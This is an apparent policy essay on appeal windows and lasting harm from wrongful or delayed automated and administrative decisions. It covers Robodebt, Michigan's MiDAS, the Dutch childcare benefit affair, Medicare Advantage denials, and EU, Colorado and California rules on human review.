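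Suppose a state mails a notice on 20 May that a mother's food benefit will stop on 1 June. If she asks for a hearing on 31 May, the benefit continues until the decision, which is due within 60 days, so the review happens before any cut takes effect. If she asks on 3 June, her appeal is still valid, but the benefit stops while she waits for the decision unless she can show a good reason for the delay.

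Slow mail can leave people less time to respond. The food aid notice period starts when the state mails the letter, so a letter that takes four days to arrive may leave only six days. For disability payments, the period starts on receipt, and the Social Security Administration (2026) tells its staff to count 15 days from the date of the notice. Kansas's Medicaid program also counts from mailing. According to KanCare's *What happens to my services while I am appealing*, members have 10 days to ask for most services to continue but 63 days to appeal.

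The default for continuing benefits during an appeal also differs. A household that appeals a food aid cut in time keeps its benefits unless it specifically declines them. A disabled worker has to choose continued payments on a separate statement. According to Mass Legal Services, a legal aid website, the worker has to do so again when moving from reconsideration to a hearing. Payments don't continue at the next level, the Appeals Council.

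A state can cut the Medicaid notice period to five days if it has facts pointing to probable fraud, which it must verify through other sources if possible. An automated fraud alert could therefore halve the time a person has to act to keep their coverage, although the alert alone should not be enough to justify the shorter notice.

### The risk of owing it back

Continued payments can become a debt. If someone receives $1,500 a month during a 15-month appeal and loses, the agency will ask for $22,500 back. Someone who is confident they are disabled but unsure they can convince a judge may reasonably turn the money down. Recipients of Supplemental Security Income, the benefit for disabled and older people with little money, can waive continued payment to avoid an overpayment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

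Disability claimants can ask the Social Security Administration not to collect overpayments from benefits continued during a medical cessation case. The agency's *Fault Determinations for Overpayments due to Benefit Continuation During Medical Cessation Cases* (2024) instructs staff to find claimants not at fault if they appealed in good faith, and to assume good faith unless they failed to cooperate without a good reason. Claimants must also be unable to repay, as Mass Legal Services explains. Those who fear the debt but need medical care can continue Medicare alone, which the agency never asks them to repay.

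In food aid, continued benefits also end when the household's approval period runs out, even if nobody has decided the appeal. The household then has to apply again.

### Waiting for a first payment

Aid pending appeal does not help people whose first application is denied, and they wait the longest. According to AARP, an organization for older Americans, an initial decision on a disability application takes about six and a half months on average, and reconsideration takes about six more. The Social Security Administration (2026) reports an average hearing wait of 266 days so far in fiscal 2026, more than 90 days shorter than in 2024. Someone who wins only at the hearing would typically have waited about 21 months, plus the time taken to file each appeal.

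The hearing wait is only a month or two shorter than the one the government conceded in *Mathews*, and it may grow. Allsup's *As SSA Projects 24% Increase In Pending Disability Hearings* (2026) cites the agency's projection that pending hearings will rise from about 281,000 to 349,000 by the end of the fiscal year. Allsup sells representation to claimants, but the projection comes from the agency's budget request.

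### Medicare Advantage refusals

Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that cover more than half of people in Medicare, require advance approval for many expensive treatments. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but public figures don't separate refusals that involved software from the rest.

KFF, a health policy research organization, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9 percent of the total. About 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

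KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the latest reversal rate, 67 percent for 2025. It covers only the six largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7 percent may not be real. It also reports reversal rates of 47 percent in privately run Medicaid plans and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

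The Medicare figures are highest for nursing care after a hospital stay. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that the insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares this with two more expensive kinds of care. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

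| Type of facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Nursing refusals look far worse than the other two types among appealed cases, but the gap is much smaller across all refusals because people appealed nursing refusals less often.

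A refusal harms a hospital patient even when an appeal overturns it. The initial refusal delayed care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge for the hospital. *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from the nursing home trade group AHCA/NCAL, cites the inspector general's finding that 17 percent of people who appealed a nursing refusal waited 10 days or more. An insurer that approves the nursing home on day ten can't restore the ten days of therapy the patient missed at the start of recovery. Suspending the refusal during the appeal would mean paying for care that couldn't be undone if the insurer turned out to be right.

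### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

The best check on these figures is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Coding experts and doctors examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They estimated that 13 percent of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that people appealed.

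Both figures can be right. Of every 100 refusals in 2019, patients appealed seven or eight, and insurers reversed about six. If 13 of the 100 were wrong, then at least seven wrong refusals stood, even if every reversal corrected a real error. The reversal rate overstated how often insurers were wrong, and yet appeals corrected less than half of the errors. (The sample covered fewer insurers than the appeal figures, so the comparison is rough.)

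People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help, which raises the reversal rate. A reversal may also reflect new evidence. If an insurer refuses a request because a scan is missing and approves it when the scan arrives, both decisions may have been correct.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there can lower the plan's quality rating. An insurer might therefore reverse its refusal for the few who appeal, whatever it thinks of their case. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic outside review, which may help explain their lower reversal rates.

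In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 percent among people who appealed after reconsideration. Of all adverse decisions, 12.2 percent were reversed. When the Court excluded reversals made at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months, the share fell to 3.3 percent. The Court gave none of these figures much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage and 30 to 40 percent of appeals involved a new medical examination.

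But the 3.3 percent figure understates how much those claimants lost. Of every 1,000 adverse decisions, about 89 were reversed at reconsideration after roughly two months, for a total of about 180 months of missing payments. Another 33 were reversed later, after a year or more, for a total of at least 400 months. The late reversals therefore matter more if the concern is how long people go without money.

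### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency later measured an error rate without waiting for people to appeal. It reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that its MiDAS system had made with no human involvement between October 2013 and August 2015, and reversed 93 percent of them. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and still reversed 44 percent. Staff involvement may have prevented many errors, but staff may also have handled a different mix of cases.

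In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described how the claimants said MiDAS worked. The system compared benefit claims with employers' records. One formula spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden income. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and allowed 10 days for a reply. If no reply came, it automatically made a finding of fraud. The person then had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state began taking their wages or tax refunds.

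Silence therefore counted against the claimant twice, first when the questionnaire went unanswered and again when the appeal period ran out.

The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and finished the review in August 2017, by which time it had refunded about $21 million. The class that later settled with the state was small compared with the roughly 34,000 findings that the agency had reversed. Some people had filed for bankruptcy in the meantime. A bankruptcy can stay on a credit report for ten years, and disputing it wouldn't help even if the debt behind it was wrong, because the entry accurately records the filing.

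### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. It compared the income people had reported to the benefit agency each fortnight with the yearly income on their tax records. If someone didn't explain a difference, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and claims benefits from January to June. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system applies that average to the months on benefits and calculates a debt, although every payment was correct.

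| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The scheme begins, with staff still handling the cases |
| July 2016 | An automated online system starts to take over |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaged income can't prove a debt |
| 27 November 2019 | The Federal Court, with the government's consent, declares one woman's debt invalid |
| 29 May 2020 | The government promises to refund A$721 million |
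| 11 June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a A$112 million settlement |
| 7 July 2023 | A royal commission publishes its report |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million |

The system automated the process by removing the staff who used to check a discrepancy with the employer before raising a debt. This required no machine learning. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

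The first letter gave people 21 days to confirm or correct their income online. It didn't explain that the system would otherwise average their earnings, and the pay slips needed to correct the figure could be several years old. Some letters went to old addresses. Deanna Amato, whose case ended in the 2019 court order, learned of her alleged debt when the government took her tax refund. Many people in Michigan learned of their alleged debts the same way.

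People could ask for a review of a debt without a strict time limit, and some won. But a win at the tribunal's first level cancelled only that person's debt. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, and the government neither appealed the rulings against averaging nor stopped using it. The scheme therefore continued for more than two and a half years after the March 2017 ruling. A review window for each person is a poor way to correct a rule that is wrong for everyone, especially if the agency can quietly concede individual cases.

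When he approved the 2021 settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. The settlement added less than A$300 per person on average, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money.

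Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. She didn't recommend a general compensation scheme, because the harms varied so much that each case would need its own assessment. Lawyers used evidence from the commission to reopen the class action, which led to a new settlement of a further A$475 million.

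### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Dutch affair was less automated, and more of the harm came from the law and officials. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to account for it later. If they missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill themselves, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also refused ordinary payment plans to many parents it considered deliberately or grossly at fault.

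From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully, including as an indicator in this model. But the case that first drew attention to the affair began with officials' suspicions about a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to several hundred of the agency's customers before asking them for proof of eligibility.

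Parents learned of these decisions by letter, often without a clear explanation of what they had done wrong. They had six weeks to object. The National Ombudsman, who investigated the Eindhoven case in 2017, found that the authority had stopped payments without enough evidence, asked for documents that parents had already sent, and taken far too long to answer objections. He recommended compensation for 232 families. Parents who went to court generally lost, because the highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment for small errors, an interpretation it did not change until 23 October 2019.

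In the Dutch childcare benefits case, people appealed in time, but no reviewer would depart from the rule behind the decisions. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to the injustice. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

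By then the government had promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent, and by 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000 of them. Many families had borrowed to repay the benefit, and their creditors could have claimed the compensation as soon as it arrived, so the government had to pause debt collection and then cancel or take over many of the debts. A refund of the original sum would have left these families with the debts they had built up while they waited.

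Some losses had no such remedy, including homes, jobs and marriages. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed outside the home. It later found that these placements were no more common than in comparable families, so the benefit decisions may not have caused most of them. Where a decision did contribute, compensation began only after the family had already spent years apart.

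## Natural experiments on harm that lasts after correction

Many of the Dutch parents lost homes, jobs or marriages, but a list of losses doesn't show how many the benefit decisions caused. In a natural experiment, a rule or chance, rather than a researcher, exposes similar people to different delays or records. If their lives then turn out differently, the delay or the record is the likely cause.

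The best examples involve human examiners and credit database entries rather than AI, but they show what harm remains after someone approves a claim or removes an entry.

### Slow and fast disability examiners

People who apply for US disability insurance risk being refused if they earn more than about $1,000 a month while they wait for a decision, so many stay out of work until they get one. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2017) examined whether this wait makes people less likely to work later. It used the records of 1,009,382 people who received a first decision in 2005, linked to tax data up to 2011.

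Examiners tend to approve the sickest applicants fastest, and those people are the least likely to work again, so simply comparing long waits with short ones would make waiting look less harmful than it is.

The researchers instead used differences between examiners. State offices assign cases to examiners more or less at random within broad types of illness. Examiners took about three months per case on average, but a slow one (at the 90th percentile) averaged 1.9 months more than a fast one (at the 10th). For each applicant, the researchers calculated how long the examiner took on everyone else's cases, which doesn't depend on the applicant's own health. If applicants with slow examiners work less afterward, the wait is the likely reason.

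The method would fail if slow examiners also approved fewer people. After adjusting for the mix of cases, Autor and colleagues found almost no correlation between examiners' speed and their approval rates (0.016). Applicants' ages and past earnings also didn't predict which kind of examiner they got.

The table shows the estimated effect of one extra month of waiting on the share of people who earned at least $1,000 in a year. The share itself is in brackets.

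| Group | Three years after the first decision | Six years after |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first decision | −0.39 percentage points (9.7%) | −0.33 points (7.5%) |
| All applicants | −0.31 points (22.4%) | −0.12 points, not distinguishable from zero (16.9%) |
| All applicants with above-median past earnings | −0.45 points (20.1%) | −0.38 points (15.5%) |

Among people approved at the first decision, an extra month kept about four in every thousand from working three years later. Few people in this group work at all, so this is 4 percent of those who do. The group's average earnings fell by $126 a year, or 8.6 percent. By the sixth year, only the effect on employment was still statistically clear.

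The program's waiting period allowed a further check. Benefits can't start until five months after a disability begins, and applicants must avoid substantial work during that time whatever the examiner does. If time out of work is what reduces later employment, a delay within those five months should make no difference. The estimated loss was 0.07 points for each month of delay inside the period and 0.46 points for each month after it. This suggests that the cause is time out of work rather than, for example, the stress of waiting. But the smaller estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a loss of about 0.42 points, so the check supports this explanation without settling it.

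### Why back pay doesn't return the time

An applicant approved late can receive up to 17 months of missed benefits, without interest. Someone approved in the ninth month receives a total worth nearly the same as someone approved in the sixth, but has spent three more months away from work. Autor and colleagues suspect that people's skills decline in the meantime. They also note that people may lose the wish to work, or that employers may be wary of a long gap. An agency can't repair any of these by correcting its records, and the gap stays on the person's résumé whoever caused it.

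The study measures delay rather than wrongful decisions, since the people approved at the first decision never needed a reversal. Even a correct decision can do lasting harm if it comes slowly.

People whom an examiner wrongly refuses usually wait much longer. Applicants who won after an initial refusal waited 28.5 months in total, compared with 3.6 months for those approved initially. At 0.31 percentage points a month, the extra 25 months would reduce employment by nearly 8 percentage points. This extrapolation is rough because the estimate comes from differences of a month or two between examiners, and later months out of work may do more or less damage than earlier ones. Some of these applicants also won because they had new evidence, not because the examiner had made a mistake.

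Besides faster review, another remedy is to change the process so that more applicants can work while they wait. Autor and colleagues suggest that this may do more for long-term employment than relaxing the work rules for people already on benefits. Continued payments alone wouldn't have this effect, because they replace income without keeping applicants in work.

### Default records in Sweden

A bad credit record can also keep people out of work, at least in Sweden. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used a policy that shortened the time a default stayed on a person's credit report. They studied people who had defaulted on a pawnshop loan. One additional year of negative information reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000. It also reduced borrowing, but only by about a quarter as much. It led more people to become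 self-employed and fewer to move.

The average loss is a poor guide to what any one person lost. Among 100 people with an extra year of bad credit, three more would be out of work, and the group would lose $100,000 in wages. If the whole loss fell on those three, each would lose about $33,000. Paying everyone $1,000 would cover the total but leave those three far short. The study can't identify them because it compares groups.

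The estimate covers employment over roughly a year, so it doesn't show whether someone who missed a job because of the record was still worse off five years later.

### Bankruptcy flags in the United States

*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) found almost the opposite pattern in the United States, with large effects on credit and almost none on jobs. The paper compares people who filed for two kinds of bankruptcy. Under Chapter 13, people repay part of their debts over three to five years, and the credit bureaus remove the bankruptcy flag seven years after the filing. Under Chapter 7, people give up some of their assets instead, and the flag stays for ten years. At seven years, therefore, only the Chapter 13 filers' records improve.

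The researchers compared how the two groups changed at that point, using data on about 300,000 people for credit and 3.5 million for employment. This method requires the groups to be on similar paths, even if they differ in other ways. That is plausible here because their credit scores and card borrowing had moved in parallel before the removal.

| Outcome for the Chapter 13 group | Before removal | Change due to removal |
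|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | +9 points in the first year, +2 in the third |
| Total credit card limit | $2,784 | +$1,328 in the third year |
| Has a mortgage | 41% | +2 percentage points in the first year |
| Has wages from an employer | 87.5% | −0.2 points in the third year, not distinguishable from zero |

The results rule out a gain in employment of more than about 0.4 points, which is less than a seventh of the Swedish effect.

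Credit recovered much more slowly than the file. A bureau removes a flag in a day, but card limits rose by only about $443 a year and were still rising in the third year. Mortgages responded faster, and the increase came only from people whose flags disappeared between 2008 and 2011, when lenders were strict. Dobbie and colleagues think these people had been waiting to buy. They could then get a mortgage, but not necessarily the house they had wanted earlier. (The comparison is less reliable for mortgages after the first year, because homeowners are more likely to choose Chapter 13.)

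These entries were accurate, so the study doesn't measure the effect of correcting errors. It is still relevant to the people in Michigan who filed for bankruptcy after a false fraud finding, because the results suggest that a flag reduces a person's borrowing until the flag is removed, even if the agency withdrew its finding long before.

Many disputes concern a single unpaid debt rather than a bankruptcy. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, studied 246,000 people and found that credit scores also rose when a charge-off (a debt the lender has given up collecting) came off their credit files. The higher scores came with more credit cards and higher limits.

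### Why the two countries differ

Dobbie and colleagues think the main reason is that financial trouble is far more common in the United States. In 2007, 20.8 percent of US households were late on a debt payment. A 2008 survey found only 0.6 percent of Swedish households behind on a mortgage and 0.7 percent behind on another loan. The surveys asked different questions, but the gap is large enough that a Swedish employer would probably see a default as a much worse sign than a US employer would.

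They also tested whether a bankruptcy flag helps predict how someone will do at work, using people whose flags had recently disappeared from the view of new lenders and employers. Within three years, these people were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card and 11.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a mortgage than people with similar credit scores who had never filed. But they were about as likely to be in the same job three years later as other workers in the same industry with similar starting pay. A US employer who ignores the flag therefore loses very little information, which may be why removing it changes so little.

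The age of the record may also matter. Most negative entries in Sweden disappear after three years, whereas the US flags lasted seven. By then, most people in the US study had a job and no particular reason to face a credit check. Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that employers may give more weight to newer entries or to other kinds, such as defaults. They found some evidence that people without work got jobs faster once the flag was gone, but this depended heavily on the statistical method.

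Evidence from US states that restrict employers' credit checks is mixed. Dobbie and colleagues found that the restrictions had little effect on people with bankruptcy flags. Friedberg and colleagues found in 2017 that the restrictions raised job-finding by 25 percent among unemployed people who had struggled to pay their expenses. Bartik and Nelson found in 2016 that the restrictions lowered job-finding among Black workers. Most of the laws took effect around the Great Recession, so their effects are hard to separate from the recession's.

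The US result is therefore good evidence that an old bankruptcy flag rarely keeps people out of a job. It is weak evidence about a recent false entry, and no evidence about a background report that wrongly lists someone else's criminal conviction, because an employer would probably take a conviction much more seriously.

### Late food aid in November 2025

During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the US government failed to fund SNAP, the federal food aid program, on time for the first time in the program's history, according to the Nutrition Policy Institute's *November 2025 SNAP Benefit Disruption* (2025). More than 40 million people were at risk of a late payment. In New York City, where about 1.8 million people rely on the program, payments were interrupted for two full weeks, according to Cather's *Assessing the Impact of the 2025 SNAP Interruption on Food Access*.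 No agency had judged these households ineligible, so the evidence from this period measures the effects of delay rather than of wrongful decisions about individuals.

The company Propel asked food aid recipients who use its services about the delay. As payments lapsed, 72 percent said they didn't have enough food, benefits or money for their basic needs. After the November payments arrived, 49 percent said so. Much of the immediate shortage seems to have eased quickly. The 49 percent doesn't measure lasting harm, because many of these households would have been short of money in an ordinary month, and we can't tell how many without a comparable figure from before the shutdown.

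Food pantries could replace only a small part of the missing aid. *SNAP recipients’ experiences during the 2025 government shutdown*, a paper on South Carolina, cites reports that some food banks saw 30 to 50 percent more people. It also notes that SNAP normally provides nine meals for every one from a pantry. Even if pantries had served 50 percent more meals, they would have replaced about 6 percent of SNAP's meals.

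The shutdown could support a natural experiment. A federal judge ordered full payment of SNAP benefits by 7 November, and the Supreme Court then temporarily halted the order. Georgetown Law's *The Battle Over SNAP Benefits and its Aftermath* explains that many states had begun paying by then, while others had held back. Two similar families could therefore have waited different lengths of time because they lived on opposite sides of a state line. But the states that paid early may also have had better-funded food pantries or other help.

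A comparison within one state would avoid that problem. California paid earlier than most states, but roughly 60 percent of the households it normally pays at the start of the month were affected, according to the Nutrition Policy Institute's *New report highlights impact of November 2025 CalFresh benefit disruption*. Researchers could compare these households with those due to be paid later in the month, and check both groups months later for unpaid rent or new debts. The institute observed charitable food sites, so its study can't show what happened to individual households.

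Longer losses of food aid are harder to interpret. PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026) reports that 5.5 million people lost food aid over the past year. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argues that the drop is too large for the new eligibility rules to explain, and that children, older people and people with disabilities are losing aid although the rules weren't aimed at them. Some of these cuts may be mistakes, but the total also includes people who found work or gave up on the paperwork, so it can't be used as a count of mistaken cuts.

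### Losses that fade, last or remain unmeasured

Statistics Netherlands' study of child placements in the Dutch affair is one of the few comparisons based on decisions a government has admitted were wrong. It covers only that one outcome and doesn't rule out harm in particular families. The government has since offered affected parents free legal aid and a support team.

| Loss | What happens once the record or payment is right | What the evidence measures |
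|---|---|---|
| Shortage of food and money | Eases within weeks for many; full recovery unknown | Delay |
| Access to credit | Card limits keep rising for at least three years | Removal of accurate records |
| Jobs missed because of a bad credit record | Sizable effect in Sweden, almost none in the US; later careers unknown | Removal of accurate records |
| Work after a long wait for disability benefits | Still lower six years later for people approved at the first decision | Delay |

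None of these studies follows people after they lose something through an error and win it back on review, so the effects on their health, housing and families are largely unmeasured. The disability study's method could help measure these effects if agencies assign appeals to judges at random and some judges are slower than others. Researchers could then compare people who won quickly with people who won slowly, provided that slow judges approve as many claims as fast ones.

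## Review rights in laws on automated decisions

When waiting for a correction can do lasting harm, a right to review is most useful if the review comes before the decision takes effect. How much a law protects someone depends on whether the decision takes effect before the review, when the person learns of the decision, how long the reviewer has, and what the decision-maker must restore. Some of the main laws are very new. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules on app-based work, and rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California apply from 1 January 2027.

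### Suspending a driver in the European Union

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their account. The Platform Work Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is meant to protect them. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, though software can still recommend the suspension. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

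A person therefore reviews the case before the driver loses access, but the driver may not know about the review yet. The platform can give its reasons at the moment the app stops working, and the directive doesn't require it to hear the driver's side first. The directive also sets no minimum time for the review, so a manager who approved a suspension every 20 seconds might comply on paper, though the platform must have enough staff for effective oversight. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing that job.

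The directive gives a platform two weeks from a request for review to answer it, but the platform must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due on 24 March, but any correction was due on 15 March. If the suspension infringed his rights, the sensible reading is that the platform must still restore the account without delay after missing that deadline, but national laws or courts may have to settle this.

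The directive requires compensation where the platform can't correct the decision, but it is less clear about a driver who gets his account back after two weeks without work. If he usually earns €600 a week, he is still €1,200 short. A separate article gives workers a right to redress, including compensation, when a platform infringes their rights under the directive. He may be able to claim the money under that article, but probably not in time to pay that month's rent.

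The platform must also take steps to avoid repeating such decisions, changing or abandoning the system if appropriate. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no effective rule of this kind, and the government kept averaging people's incomes long after individuals had won their cases.

Some self-employed drivers may have no right to written reasons or a review, because the directive excludes "business users" from these rights. The term comes from a 2019 EU regulation and covers people who offer goods or services to consumers through certain online intermediaries. The National Law Review, a legal news site, says the exclusion covers independent contractors in general. That seems too broad, because the directive's rules on algorithmic management also protect people without an employment contract. The requirement that a human make the decision still applies to business users.

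### Four countries out of 27

A directive tells EU countries what their laws must achieve, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until the country has adopted such a law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four countries missed the 2 December deadline for doing so. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in Haász's (2026) article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the others were debating legislation at the start of the month, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

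Elsewhere, a suspended driver can still use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them. In the first two cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It generally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the case is complex. The decision can stay in effect in the meantime.

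Article 22 is also easier to avoid than the directive, because it doesn't apply if a person has had a real part in the decision, while the directive's right to review covers decisions that software merely supports. But Article 22 can cover companies further removed from the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Someone in Carmen Arroyo's position might therefore have a claim against the firm that produced a tenant score as well as against the landlord.

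Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them. This would help a reviewer who has the authority to act but lacks the technical means. The article doesn't give the affected person a review window. The Act's high-risk list covers software that manages workers but not ordinary tenant screening. The EU has postponed the start of Article 14's obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit.

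### Thirty days to explain in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about home leases, loans, jobs, education, public benefits and some other services. It covers any decision that software materially influenced, even if a person made the final choice.

A landlord who uses such software must post a general notice beforehand. If the landlord then rejects an applicant, they must explain the decision within 30 days. The applicant can ask how to correct wrong data and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, look at relevant evidence, and not simply default to the software's answer. But the act sets no deadline for the review, doesn't suspend the decision during it, and doesn't specify what the landlord must restore if the applicant wins.

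Most app-based drivers would get little from this act. It covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and platforms usually treat drivers as contractors. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology, including identity checks, which are a plausible reason for suspending a driver.

Rejected tenants can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Before taking action, the attorney general must give the landlord notice and 60 days to fix any violation that can still be fixed, unless the landlord broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A landlord who ignored one request for review might therefore face no penalty for months, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

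### What the draft rules would add

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before 1 January, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would fill some of the gaps. It would require a company to suspend the adverse decision during the review "where possible", confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the rules still weren't final at a public hearing on 26 October.

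The August draft makes reversibility one of seven factors in deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable. If the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", such as housing, a review counts as commercially reasonable unless the company shows that it is technically or financially impossible or that it couldn't change the outcome.

That last exception could defeat the purpose of the presumption. If a landlord rejects an applicant on 1 March and sends the explanation on 31 March, the apartment may already have a new tenant. The landlord could then argue that a review wouldn't change anything. The applicant could lose the review because the harm is irreversible, even though irreversible harm is a strong reason to have one.

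The draft works better for tenants than for applicants. In one of its examples, a property company uses software in deciding not to renew a tenant's lease, partly because of past violations. The software had no record that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Suspending the decision would let the tenant stay and keep paying rent while a person reviewed the new evidence. Applicants like the Arroyos would gain little from a suspended refusal unless the landlord also kept an apartment free.

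Another example is less convincing. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low. The draft says the reviewer needn't look at the underlying evidence. If the score was low because it wrongly included a stranger's debt, the reviewer would uphold the refusal, and the customer would have to start again with the credit bureau.

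The draft also bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in the human review. This would keep reviewers from deferring to a second automated system, but it might rule out tools like the assistant that helped law students find defects in debt cases.

### Opting out in California

California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes that the two states have very different thresholds and that many automated systems may fall outside California's rules. Those rules apply only to businesses that meet the conditions of the state's privacy law, such as a minimum revenue, so a landlord with a few apartments would usually be exempt. They also cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, whereas Colorado's act covers software that only influences the decision. Unlike Colorado's act, California's rules can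 cover contract work.

A covered business must tell people before it uses the software for a significant decision, and must generally let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

Opting out prevents the automated decision, so there is nothing to undo, whereas people who appeal may already have lost the apartment they applied for. But few people are likely to opt out of a system before it has harmed them, while a refusal gives them an obvious reason to appeal. The right to appeal may therefore help more people, even though it helps them later.

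### One driver and one tenant

In a hypothetical case, an Italian platform suspends a driver and a Colorado landlord rejects a tenant, both on 1 March 2027. The driver and the tenant each receive the explanation on the last permitted day and immediately ask for a review. The table uses the directive's minimum terms for the driver.

| | Driver under the EU directive | Tenant under Colorado's act | Tenant if the August draft became final |
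|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision take effect before the review? | Yes, but a human must have made it | Yes | Yes, unless the landlord can suspend it |
| When is the explanation due? | 1 March | 31 March | 31 March |
| When is the result of the review due? | 15 March | No deadline | 15 May |
| What must the company restore? | The account, or compensation if it can't | Not specified | Not specified |

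A review can help the driver more than the tenant. The driver could be working again after two weeks, and there will still be customers when he returns. The tenant could wait 75 days under the draft, and the apartment is unlikely to be free by then. Even an immediate review on 31 March might be too late.

For the tenant, a faster explanation would help more than a faster review. If the landlord explained the refusal the day it was made and the review still took 45 days, the result would come on 15 April instead of 15 May. More importantly, the tenant could send the landlord a missing document while the apartment might still be available. Job applicants get a similar chance to respond when a US employer gives the required early notice of a background report.

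### Canada's four levels

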